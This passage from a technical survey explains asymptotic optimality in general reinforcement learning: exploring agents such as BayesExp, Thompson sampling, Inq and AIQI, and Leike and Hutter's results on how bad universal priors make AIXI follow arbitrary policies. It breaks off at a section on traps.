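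The designer can also choose a smaller class. If a program can list the environments in the class, then a program with a source of random numbers can implement Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent. One such class is the set of all finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

The discount function is harder to choose because the two standards can favour different horizons. A Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes if its horizon grows without limit. In the class of all computable environments, a deterministic agent can be weakly optimal only if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. A horizon that grows like √t satisfies both conditions. But the discount function also represents how much the designer cares about later rewards, so changing it to satisfy a theorem changes the agent's goal.

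Lattimore and Hutter call the choice of discount function a major philosophical challenge, and they consider avoiding it by not discounting rewards. The agent would maximise its total reward, and the theory would cover only environments in which that total never exceeds 1. They report that all their negative results still hold without discounting, but their proof that a weakly optimal agent exists does not.

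Lattimore and Hutter also concede that people usually care about how an agent behaves long before the limit. A designer might therefore ask for a bound on the number of mistakes, as in the PAC-MDP standard. But Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that no finite bound is achievable for some environment classes. Lattimore and Hutter also suggest looking for a weaker standard that is still useful.

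## Agents that never stop exploring, 2011 to 2026

The weakly optimal agent that Lattimore and Hutter constructed in 2011 explores in bursts of random actions. It eventually performs every finite test, but this can take a very long time. If it chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, the chance that a 29-step burst matches a particular 29-step test is about one in 537 million. Later agents use what they have learned to decide what to explore.

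### Optimism

In 2012, Sunehag and Hutter proposed an agent that assumes the best. For a finite class of deterministic environments, it repeats three steps:

1. Discard every environment that contradicts the history.
2. Among the remaining environments, pick the one with the highest optimal value.
3. Follow the optimal policy for that environment until one of its predictions turns out to be wrong.

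The agent never discards the true environment, so the predicted reward in the environment it picks is at least as high as any policy could get in the true one. If that environment's predictions never fail, the agent receives the predicted reward and so acts optimally. If they fail, the agent discards that environment for good. This can happen only once for each false environment, so the agent's shortfall from optimal reward eventually reaches zero and stays there.

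The same reasoning limits the number of bad steps. If the next failed prediction is at least an effective horizon away, the agent collects all but ε of the predicted reward, so its shortfall is at most ε. With 100 environments, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall can exceed 0.01 at no more than 99 × 459 = 45,441 steps.

In the earlier example with two environments, a Bayes-optimal agent never tried machine B because it gave a weight of only 0.05 to the environment where B is good. The optimistic agent uses no weights, so it tries B at once and moves to A if B pays nothing.

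Sunehag and Hutter extended the result to environments that involve chance and to compact classes, where finitely many environments can approximate all the others as closely as one likes. A single surprise can't rule out an environment that involves chance, so the agent has to discard environments that have become much less likely than others, with a small risk of discarding the true one.

Optimism fails in larger classes, such as the one consisting of Orseau's environment μ and its twins. Whenever the agent is at the crossroads, the history is consistent with a twin in which the exploring action has just begun to yield reward. The optimistic agent therefore enters the corridor every time. In μ it never receives any reward, although the safe action would give it 1/2 at every step.

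### BayesExp

BayesExp, from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. It measures information by how much an experience changes the agent's beliefs. If the history h grows by a further stretch h′, the information gain is

Σ w(ν | hh′) · log( w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) ),

with the sum running over the class. With logarithms to base 2, an experiment that reveals for certain which of two equally likely environments is the true one gains one bit. Watching tosses of a coin whose odds the agent already knows gains nothing. Leike contrasts this with an agent that seeks out unpredictable observations, which noise can distract.

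The designer chooses thresholds εₜ that shrink towards zero as t grows. At step t, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the policy with the largest expected information gain over the effective horizon for εₜ.
2. If that gain is above εₜ, it follows the policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal action and then checks again.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class, including classes with stochastic environments, if the horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than t. The proof has to show that the agent acts well when it isn't exploring, and that exploration takes up a vanishing share of its time.

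When no policy has an expected gain above the threshold, the true environment μ and the mixture ξ must make similar predictions about every policy, even those the agent has never followed. For example, suppose μ has a posterior weight of 0.1 and no policy has an expected gain above 0.0002, using natural logarithms. For any policy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of μ and ξ is at most 0.0002/0.1 = 0.002. By a standard inequality, their probabilities for any event within the horizon differ by at most about 0.03, so the mixture is accurate enough for planning.

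Exploration becomes rare because the agent has a limited amount to learn. The total expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. If the entropy is 20 bits, the agent can make at most 2,000 explorations on average while the threshold is at least 0.01 bits. With γ = 0.99, each lasts at most 459 steps, so together they take at most 918,000 steps, which is less than 1% of the first 100 million. This average is over environments drawn from the prior, and in a particular environment μ the expected number of explorations could be up to 1/w(μ) times larger. As the threshold falls, the agent makes more and longer explorations, so the designer has to lower it slowly enough that exploration takes up a shrinking share of the time.

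In Orseau's example, BayesExp eventually tests every twin. A twin keeps at least its prior weight until the agent tests it, so the expected information from the test stays above some positive number, and the threshold eventually falls below that number.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a method for bandit problems in which the player tries a machine as often as it is likely to be the best. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* adapts it to any countable class. The agent repeats two steps:

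1. Draw an environment ρ at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, with an ε that shrinks as the agent ages.

As mentioned earlier, this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean under every discount function.

Drawing an environment at random has a very different effect from averaging over all of them. The agent at the crossroads assigns probability 0.7 to μ and 0.3 to an environment in which the exploring action already yields reward. A Bayes-optimal agent with these beliefs never explores. Thompson sampling draws the better environment with probability 0.3 each time, so the chance that it hasn't explored after ten draws is under 3%.

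The proof compares predictions about the agent's own future. As with AIXI, the agent learns to predict what will happen under its own policy, and most of the posterior weight ends up on environments that agree with these predictions. The posterior weights also settle down. At a late enough draw, the selected environment ρ falls into one of three groups:

- It is outside a finite set that holds nearly all the posterior weight. The probability of this is at most some small δ.
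- Its predictions about the agent's own policy still differ noticeably from those of the mixture. The probability of this is at most 4δ.
- It is in the finite set and its predictions are close to the mixture's. The optimal policy for ρ is then nearly optimal in the true environment μ.

The last claim needs an argument, because ρ and μ could give similar predictions under the agent's usual behavior but different ones under a particular policy. Thompson sampling rules this out because each draw has at least some minimum probability of selecting the optimal policy for any given environment in the finite set. Suppose this minimum is 0.1. A stretch of one horizon may include a new draw, so the agent follows a given one of these policies throughout the stretch with probability at least 0.1² = 0.01. The difference between ρ's and μ's predictions under that policy is therefore at most 100 times the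 difference under the agent's actual behavior. Once the difference under the actual behavior falls below 0.0002, the difference under that policy must be below 0.02.

It follows that the best policy for μ would do nearly as well in ρ as in μ. The best policy for ρ does at least as well in ρ as that policy, and nearly as well in μ as in ρ, so its value in μ is close to the best possible. Allowing for the small chance that the posterior hasn't settled yet, the paper shows that the shortfall is below 6β with probability at least 1 − 6δ, where β and δ can be as small as one likes.

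Bayes-optimal agents and Thompson sampling agents both learn to predict their own futures. But a Bayes-optimal agent follows only the policy it prefers, while a Thompson sampling agent has some chance of following the best policy for each environment that keeps a substantial posterior weight.

### A walk that the agent doesn't break off

Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. The paper shows this with a two-action version of the earlier, longer path that unlocks at an unknown time. The agent can collect a reward of 1/2 at every step or take the path. As before, it has to check the path infinitely often.

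Suppose the path is permanently closed and the agent has taken the first of the two actions. It would do best to turn back, but it goes on because it is following a policy for an environment in which the path is open. With γ = 0.99, turning back has a value of 0.495 and going on has a value of at most 0.490. The agent falls short by about 0.005, and with probability one this happens infinitely often. Its expected shortfall still goes to zero because the walks become rare.

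The paper suggests that drawing a new environment at every step might restore strong optimality, given strong assumptions about the discount. It also leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the proof shows only optimality in mean.

### Inq

In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter published Inq (short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"), the first agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Like BayesExp, Inq explores to gain information, but it decides at every step whether to keep exploring.

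Inq considers what its designers call expeditions. An expedition of length m is the plan with the highest expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq looks at expeditions of every length that start now, as well as those it could have started earlier and would still be on. It takes the next action of an expedition of length m that started k steps ago with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G },

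where G is the information that the expedition was expected to gain when it started and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The upper limits 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1 over all values of m and k, so the total probability of exploring never exceeds 1. When Inq isn't exploring, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

To complete a six-step expedition, Inq has to select it six times in a row. Each selection has a probability of at most 1/252, so the probability of all six is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The designers acknowledge that this may seem inefficient, but committing to long expeditions would make the agent's value drop sharply infinitely often. On the two-action path, for instance, an old Inq that has taken the first action isn't committed to the second and will very probably turn back, so its shortfall there is tiny.

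The guarantee requires a prior with finite entropy and a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Let p be the probability of selecting an expedition of length m at a given step. Inq completes the expedition with probability at least pᵐ, and the formula implies an expected gain of at least p/η. The expected gain from expeditions starting at that step is therefore at least pᵐ⁺¹/η. Since the total gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior, p must go to zero with probability one.

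Inq therefore explores less and less, and loses less and less reward by doing so. Since p can go to zero only if the expected information gain does too, even the most informative plan of any given length is eventually expected to yield almost no new information. The mixture then predicts the results of every plan correctly over that length, so the Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal in the true environment.

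The bound used in this proof is very loose. With η = 1, a prior entropy of 10 and a weight of 0.01 for the true environment, it allows p to exceed 0.001 for six-step expeditions at up to 6 × 10²⁴ steps on average. Inq may learn much faster in practice, but the proof doesn't show that.

The proof also doesn't extend to a growing horizon. Inq's errors vanish over any fixed number of future steps, but the number of steps that matter might grow faster than Inq can learn about them. The paper "tenuously" suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

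| Agent | Environment class | Discount | Asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic agent | Finite and deterministic | Geometric | Strong |
| BayesExp | Countable | Horizon grows more slowly than t | Weak |
| Thompson sampling | Countable | Any | In mean |
| Inq | Countable | Bounded horizon | Strong |

BayesExp and Inq explore anything that might teach them something, even if it can't affect their reward. If one action shows the next digit of an unknown number and never gives any reward, both will spend time reading digits. Thompson sampling takes an action only if it is part of the best policy for some environment, so it ignores the digits. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* therefore calls Thompson sampling's exploration more "reward-oriented". But Thompson sampling may never learn to predict the results of policies that aren't optimal in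 any environment.

### The price of exploration

The same paper uses a class of n bandits, each with n + 1 arms, to show how much reward an agent can lose by exploring. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε. In each bandit, a different one of the other arms gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0.

With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and equal prior weights, the Bayes-optimal policy is to pull arm 1 forever, since finding the better arm would add only 0.001 per step. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 1 because it isn't the best arm in any of the bandits. If the agent makes a new draw after every pull, it tries the other arms one by one and pulls about 500 that give no reward before it finds the right one. Over the first 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy has a regret of εn = 1, while Thompson sampling has a regret of about n/2 = 500. The Bayes-optimal policy's value in the mixture at the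 start is 0.999, compared with about 0.10 for Thompson sampling.

The version with the optimality proof does even worse here. It follows the policy for each drawn bandit for a whole horizon, so it keeps pulling an arm that has already given no reward. With a horizon of 459 steps, it tries only three arms in the first 1,000 steps.

The comparison reverses over a longer period. Thompson sampling with a draw after every pull loses nothing more once it has found the best arm, while the Bayes-optimal policy keeps losing 0.001 per step. Their regrets are equal after about 500,000 steps.

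Every asymptotically optimal agent incurs this loss, as Thompson sampling does, because it has to search for the best arm. An agent that never finds that arm falls short by 0.001 forever. Averaged over the 1,000 bandits, any search takes about 500 failed pulls. An agent can only choose when to make them, and a discounting agent prefers to make them late.

The paper describes a way to do this within Thompson sampling. It requires the mixture ξ to be one of the environments in the class, as it is in the wider class used for AIXI, which includes environments that may end. The designer gives ξ a prior weight close to 1, which Bayes' rule never changes because ξ predicts exactly what the mixture predicts. With a weight of 0.999, the agent draws ξ 999 times out of 1,000 on average, and each time follows the Bayes-optimal policy for the next horizon. On the remaining draws, it explores as before.

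If the horizon at each draw covers at least 99% of the remaining discount weight, this agent's value in the mixture is within about 0.001 of the best possible. This bound holds at every draw as well as at the start, so the agent stays closer to Bayes-optimality than one that switches policies at a fixed step. The designer can make the gap arbitrarily small without invalidating the proof of optimality in mean.

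In the bandit class, with a new draw after every pull, such an agent has regret of about 2 over the first 1,000 steps. But it tries a new arm only once in 1,000 steps, so it takes about 500,000 steps to find the best arm. By then it has lost about 500 to failed pulls and another 500 to pulling arm 1. The total of about 1,000 is twice what ordinary Thompson sampling loses.

### Grid-world experiments

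In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used Aslanides's AIXIjs software to compare several of these agents in simple grid worlds. The paper on Inq used the same software and followed their conventions. The agent moves around a grid, looking for a dispenser in one of the cells. Each time it enters that cell, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75.

The agents can't calculate optimal policies exactly, so they estimate them by simulating possible futures. In the Inq experiments, each agent used 600 simulations to plan six steps ahead, with γ = 0.99 and η = 1. The results are averages over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq again performed about as well as BayesExp, and both did better than Thompson sampling.

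*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* attributes the difference to the short planning horizon. Thompson sampling draws a possible location for the dispenser and tries to go there. If that location is more than six steps away, none of the simulations reach it, so every action looks equally good and the agent moves at random. From a corner, the agent can reach at most 27 other cells in six steps, out of 99 on the small grid and 399 on the large one. Inq and BayesExp don't have this problem because they can gain information by entering any unvisited cell nearby.

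The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Thompson sampling with a good planner. An agent that could plan for its whole effective horizon of 459 steps would walk straight to the drawn location. The test also can't distinguish the agents by their guarantees, because the dispenser doesn't move and an agent that stopped exploring after finding it would do just as well. With a six-step horizon, though, seeking information seems to be the more robust way to search a large space.

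### AIQI

All the agents described so far plan using a set of hypotheses about their environment. Most reinforcement learning in practice is model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward its actions lead to. AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in February 2026, is the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

AIQI acts at random with probability τ and otherwise takes the action for which it predicts the most reward over the next H steps. It can check a prediction only H steps later, so it uses N separate predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor then has the result of its last prediction before it makes the next. AIQI also rounds the results to one of M levels.

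The proof shows that AIQI's predictions become accurate for its own behavior. They also become accurate for other behavior, because AIQI's random actions give it some chance of following any given plan for a limited number of steps. AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest prediction, so eventually it can gain almost nothing by changing a single action. Kim and Lee then show that such an agent can also gain little by changing many actions, because the gain from a long plan is at most the discounted sum of the small gains at each step, plus a remainder from after the plan ends.

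With γ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees that AIQI comes within ε = 0.1 of the optimum only if it acts at random at most once in 10,000 steps. It also requires at least 10,000 levels, predictions that cover 917 steps and at least 1,307 predictors. The proof covers alternative plans up to 390 steps long, and with two actions, the chance of following a particular plan at random could be as low as 10⁻¹⁶⁷⁷. The proof therefore requires the predictors' error to fall below about 10⁻¹⁶⁸², which may take an extremely long time.

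Kim and Lee also built a version of AIQI that can run on a computer and compared it with an approximation of AIXI on rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simplified form of poker and a 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. For the same computing time, AIQI did better in all three. It doesn't have to simulate possible futures, so it could take many more steps. But the comparison put AIXI at a disadvantage. If the exploration rates in the paper's settings decay at every step, the AIXI agent acted at random with a probability of at least 0.6 throughout its learning period of 5,000 steps. Kim and Lee note that the AIXI agent can reach optimal performance with far more computation. Their AIQI agent used N = H, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

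### The grain of truth

The proof for AIQI relies on the grain-of-truth condition, which requires each predictor's hypotheses to include the correct one about the agent's own future rewards. This condition is harder to satisfy than AIXI's requirement that the prior give the true environment positive weight, because AIQI's rewards depend on its own hypotheses.

Even a very large set of hypotheses may not include the correct one. If the set contained every computable way of predicting rewards, AIQI would have to average over all of them, which no program can do. Its behavior would then generally be incomputable, and so would the correct prediction of its rewards, which would therefore be missing from the set.

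The reflective oracle solves this problem. If AIQI's hypotheses are all those that programs with access to the oracle can estimate, such a program can also estimate AIQI's own behavior, so the correct hypothesis is in the set. The theorem then covers every computable environment. The implemented version has no oracle. It uses a family of simple sequence models, and nothing guarantees that one of them describes the agent's future rewards.

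Grain-of-truth conditions matter most when several learning agents share an environment, because each agent must then predict the others. Leike constructed a class of environments large enough to include such agents, and showed that Thompson sampling agents using this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain much by changing its policy alone. Kim and Lee proved the same for AIQI. These results partly address Lattimore and Hutter's worry about an arms race between learners, but only for agents that satisfy the condition.

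AIQI also has a disadvantage because it learns only about its own behavior. Suppose a task consists of rounds with two actions each. Pressing the left button twice gives a reward of 1, pressing it only the first time gives 0, and starting with any other button gives 0.3. AIQI takes over from a policy that, after pressing left once, presses it again only 15% of the time. Starting with left has therefore earned 0.15 on average, so AIQI prefers another button. An agent with a model of the environment could learn from the same record that pressing left twice always earns 1. Kim and Lee use a similar example to prove that AIQI isn't self-optimizing in Hutter's sense, whereas AIXI is self-optimizing whenever any policy is.

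### Why AIQI doesn't refute Orseau's theorem

Kim and Lee describe AIQI as both "strong asymptotically ε-optimal" and "asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal". Orseau's theorem applies to agents that take a Bayes-optimal action after every history, which AIQI does not do. Asymptotic ε-Bayes-optimality only requires AIQI's value in the mixture ξ to eventually come within ε of the best possible value on the history that AIQI produces.

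The Bayesian half of the claim also follows from the asymptotic half. Kim and Lee prove that any agent whose shortfall eventually stays within ε in every environment of the class also comes within ε of the best value in the mixture. This is the probability-one version of the earlier result for agents that are optimal in mean. It also applies to Inq for every ε above zero, so Inq already approached both standards in 2019 without needing a grain of truth. AIQI is new because it does so without a model of the environment.

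AIQI still behaves differently from a Bayes-optimal agent at Orseau's crossroads. With the settings for ε = 0.1 and two actions, AIQI eventually takes the safe action on all but one step in 20,000. On that step, it enters the corridor and loses almost all of the 0.5 in value it could have had. Before the random choice, this risk lowers its value by only about 0.0025, well within the permitted 0.1. AIQI can therefore remain nearly Bayes-optimal by this measure while it keeps checking the corridor forever. A Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops visiting the corridor, which is why it fails in the twin environment and AIQI doesn't.

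## How the choice of prior decides what a Bayes-optimal agent does, 2015 to 2017

Orseau's theorem holds for every prior that gives each computable environment a positive weight, so AIXI must fail in some environment, though it might still do well in ordinary tasks. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter found that the prior determines whether AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem, every Markov decision process, or at least every sequence prediction task. With a bad prior, it can fail at all of these tasks. For any computable policy, however bad, there is a prior that makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. We can therefore predict little about an agent's behavior from its Bayes-optimality unless we have a reason to accept its prior.

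### Where a universal prior leaves room for choice

In AIXI's prior weight 2^(−K), the program length K depends on the programming language. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe in one language might take 50 in another, which would cut its weight from about one in a million to less than one in a million billion. Theorists treat the choice of language as the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. Any such machine can run any other's programs with a suitable compiler, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of a compiler.

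For a learner that only predicts, a worse machine adds only a limited number of errors. Suppose each program in the prior predicts a whole sequence of bits, and the learner always guesses the bit with more weight behind it. When it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong bit, and Bayes' rule eliminates the programs that predicted it. After n errors, at most 2^(−n) of the weight is left. The true program keeps its initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits, so the learner makes at most K errors. If the true program is 50 bits longer on another machine, the limit rises by 50 errors over an infinite sequence.

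Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee exists for AIXI.

### The dogmatic prior

Their main example is a prior that makes AIXI follow a policy of the designer's choosing, which they compare to a dogmatic ideology. Leike gives a version of the construction with three steps:

1. Choose any computable deterministic policy π, the dogma.
2. For each environment ν, write a copy that behaves exactly like ν for as long as the agent follows the dogma. From the first departure on, the copy gives a reward of 0 forever.
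3. Leave a small share ε of ν's weight where it is and move the rest to the copy.

The copy is computable because ν and π are, so it was already in AIXI's class. Every environment still has a positive weight under the new prior.

While the agent follows the dogma, ν and its copy assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so their relative weights never change, as with Orseau's twins. The agent could get evidence against the copies only by departing from the dogma.

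Following the dogma has the same value under the new prior as under the old one, because the copies reward it exactly as the originals do. Any other action has a value of at most

ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε,

since the copies give nothing after a departure and the originals give at most 1. So whenever the old mixture expects the dogma to earn more than ε, the dogma's next action is the only Bayes-optimal one. The agent departs from the dogma only if its prospects under it are already so poor that it has little to lose.

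For example, suppose machine A always gives a reward of 0.1 and machine B always gives a reward of 1. The dogma is to play A forever, and ε is 0.01. The agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to the true environment and 0.99 to a copy in which playing B ends all reward. To the agent, playing A has a value of 0.1 and playing B has a value of 0.01, so it never tries B and gets 0.9 less reward at every step than it could.

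In Orseau's proof, the agent may explore many times before it stops, whereas a dogmatic prior can prevent even one exploratory action. A patient agent loses very little by trying an ordinary bad machine once, but an agent with a dogmatic prior believes that trying B would probably lose it everything, however far ahead it looks.

The construction requires environments that can punish the agent forever. A class of ergodic Markov decision processes doesn't contain the copies, so Hutter's guarantee for agents with a growing horizon still holds there. Leike points out that the guarantee requires restricting the agent's class as well as the task. Even when AIXI faces an ordinary bandit problem, its class contains the copies, so a dogmatic prior can keep it on any arm that gives some reward.

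### A third of the bits

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to a task in which the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The dogma is to guess every third bit correctly and the others wrongly. A program can do this for a computable sequence by calculating each bit and giving the opposite two times out of three.

With γ = 0.99, the value of this dogma never falls below about 0.33. If the old prior gave this deterministic task a weight of 0.01, the dogma's value under the old mixture is always at least 0.0033, by the same reasoning as in Orseau's proof. A designer can therefore keep the agent following the dogma forever by setting ε to 0.003. In the first million steps, the agent guesses about 333,000 bits correctly, while random guessing would get about 500,000 right.

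The agent sees every bit of the sequence and eventually learns to predict the next one almost with certainty. But it also believes that giving the right answer when the dogma requires the wrong one would very probably end all future reward.

Leike and Hutter note that the dogma fails if the agent has a one-step horizon, meaning it cares only about the next reward. Whenever the dogma prescribes a wrong guess, such an agent eventually expects almost no reward for obeying, so it gives the right answer. It then receives a reward of 1, which is impossible in every punishing copy, so Bayes' rule eliminates all the copies at once.

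The dogmatic prior is a small change when measured in bits. With ε = 0.01, every environment keeps at least 1% of its old weight, a loss of at most 6.6 bits. If a predictor could make at most 100 errors under its old prior, this loss raises the limit to 106. The same loss can make AIXI follow a bad policy forever. The predictor recovers because misplaced weight leads to wrong guesses, which reduce that weight, but AIXI's misplaced weight keeps it from taking the only actions that could show the mistake.

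### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's second bad prior concerns an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Suppose it has two actions to choose from. The designer picks a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program.

All combinations of these bits have the same weight, so at every step each action is equally likely to have the effect of either action. It is as if a hidden coin toss before every pull decided which of two levers was which. Left and right are therefore equally good, whatever the agent has learned from earlier pulls. Every policy has the same value in the mixture and is Bayes-optimal, so AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

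This prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. All its programs are longer than m bits, and the designer has to change the machine if the agent's lifetime increases. It is also bad for prediction, since m extra bits allow m extra errors, enough for one at every step of the agent's lifetime.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

These results also affect a well-known attempt to define intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter collected definitions from many fields and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, the intelligence of a policy π is

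Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over the class, w is a prior that favours simple environments, and V is the value at the start. By linearity, this is the policy's value in the mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score if its prior is the one used in the formula.

AIXI may score very badly if its prior differs from the formula's. The policy that minimises expected reward under the formula's prior has the lowest possible score. No program can compute this policy, but a finite table can list what it does after every possible history of up to 459 steps. With γ = 0.99, a program that follows the table scores within 0.01 of the minimum. The designer can make that program the dogma and choose ε small enough for AIXI to follow it for all 459 steps, so that AIXI also scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter title this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid".

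One can also keep AIXI the same and change the prior in the intelligence measure. For example, the measure could give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because whether it is the most intelligent agent depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

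### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a standard that doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In a small class, this can rule out many policies. For example, if the class contains a single bandit with one best machine, only a policy that always plays that machine is Pareto optimal.

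Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose instead that some policy σ does better than π in one environment and at least as well in all the others. The two policies must then take different actions after some shared history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which reproduces the observations and rewards of that history whatever the agent does. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. π therefore does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

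Both policies earn the same up to that point and π earns more afterwards, so σ does worse than π in the buddy environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action. Leike extends the proof to randomised policies by rewarding an action that π takes with a higher probability than σ does.

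An agent that repeats the same action forever is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is one that tries to minimise its reward. The buddy environment is simple, with finitely many hidden states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in many smaller classes of environments.

### The search for a natural prior

One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. On an ordinary machine, the program for a punishing copy of an environment has to describe the original environment, the dogma and the punishment for departing from it. If the dogma and the punishment take 30 bits to describe, the copy has about a billionth of the original's weight, so the threat of punishment gives the agent little reason to follow the dogma. A dogmatic prior keeps the agent following the dogma only because the designer picks a machine on which the punishing copies have unusually short programs.

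Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and hope that their results will help in the search for a natural one. But nobody has found a good definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, based on the length of the compiler, and looked for a stationary distribution, which would have given each machine a definite weight. He found that none exists. Legg and Joel Veness suggested a symmetric prior under which an agent that acts at random has intelligence exactly 1/2. This condition fixes one point on the scale, but many priors satisfy it.

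One could also require short compilers between the chosen machine and some reference machine, so that an environment that needs a long program on one cannot have a very short program on the other. Leike lists upper limits on the compiler lengths for the bad priors, including a third prior that he calls the Gödel prior.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the reference machine on the bad one | What the compiler in the other direction has to describe |
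|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | The lifetime m |
| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | The dogma and ε |
| Gödel | 0 | A system of arithmetic |

With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits in one direction. In the other direction, most of the extra bits describe the dogma, and that description can be short for a policy such as "always play A". A limit on compiler length would therefore exclude complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones. It also would not settle which reference machine to use.

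The Gödel prior passes the first test perfectly because its machine always gives the same output as the reference machine. But it prevents AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, from ever acting. AIXItl runs only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate their own value. While the Gödel prior's machine runs a program, it also searches for a contradiction in standard arithmetic. If it found one, it would report a value of 2, above the maximum of 1. Proving that a program never overstates its value therefore requires proving that the search never succeeds, which means proving that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so AIXItl has no program it can run.

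### Which standard deserves the name

Leike writes that his results seriously challenge Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal. Every policy is Pareto optimal. Bayes-optimality, maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence and a standard called balanced Pareto optimality all mean having the highest value in the mixture at the start, so they depend on the prior. For these reasons, he rejects all of the eight standards he compares except asymptotic optimality. In 2017, Aslanides likewise presented the dogmatic prior as a second negative result about Bayesian agents, alongside Orseau's theorem.

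A defender of Bayes-optimality can answer that an agent has to act on some beliefs. The asymptotically optimal agents BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq also start from a prior, and a bad one can mislead them for a long time. Suppose a Thompson sampling agent has the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01. Ninety-nine times out of 100, it draws a punishing copy and follows the dogma for the next horizon. With a horizon of 459 steps, it follows the dogma for about 45,000 steps on average before it first draws an original environment. Once it departs from the dogma and still receives a reward, it rules out the copies permanently. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior may never do so. But if ε is one in a billion, the Thompson sampling agent's average wait is about 459 billion steps.

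Asymptotic optimality also does not constrain behavior over any finite period, so an agent can follow any computable policy for a trillion steps and still meet the standard. The complaint that Bayes-optimality allows any computable policy therefore applies equally to asymptotic optimality over such a period. Asymptotic optimality is stricter only in requiring the agent to eventually abandon a bad policy.

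Leike acknowledges this weakness. He thinks such a standard conflicts with discounting, which gives priority to the present. He would prefer finite-time guarantees but doubts that they are possible here. Both his thesis and the 2015 paper leave open what a good standard would be.

Hutter and Legg return to the choice of prior in *From AGI to ASI*, written with colleagues mostly at Google DeepMind. They argue that a preference for simple environments follows from first principles and so isn't arbitrary. They report a common view that the choice of universal machine doesn't matter in the limit, since any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed size, but add that it may matter in practice. The common view is right about prediction, but the dogmatic prior shows that it is wrong about action, because a 7-bit interpreter can make the difference between an agent that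 explores and one that never does.

They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Such data could correct a dogmatic prior if it showed what happened when others took the actions the agent avoids. They also mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for AI systems that must be useful in this one. For the theory's open problems, they refer readers to a 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt.

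## Traps, and agents that ask for help, 2016 to 2021

An agent that explores forever can eventually correct a bad prior, if it survives the exploration. The general theory allows environments where a single action does permanent harm. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers worked out how such environments affect asymptotic optimality and designed agents that leave dangerous exploration to a helper.

### One irreversible choice

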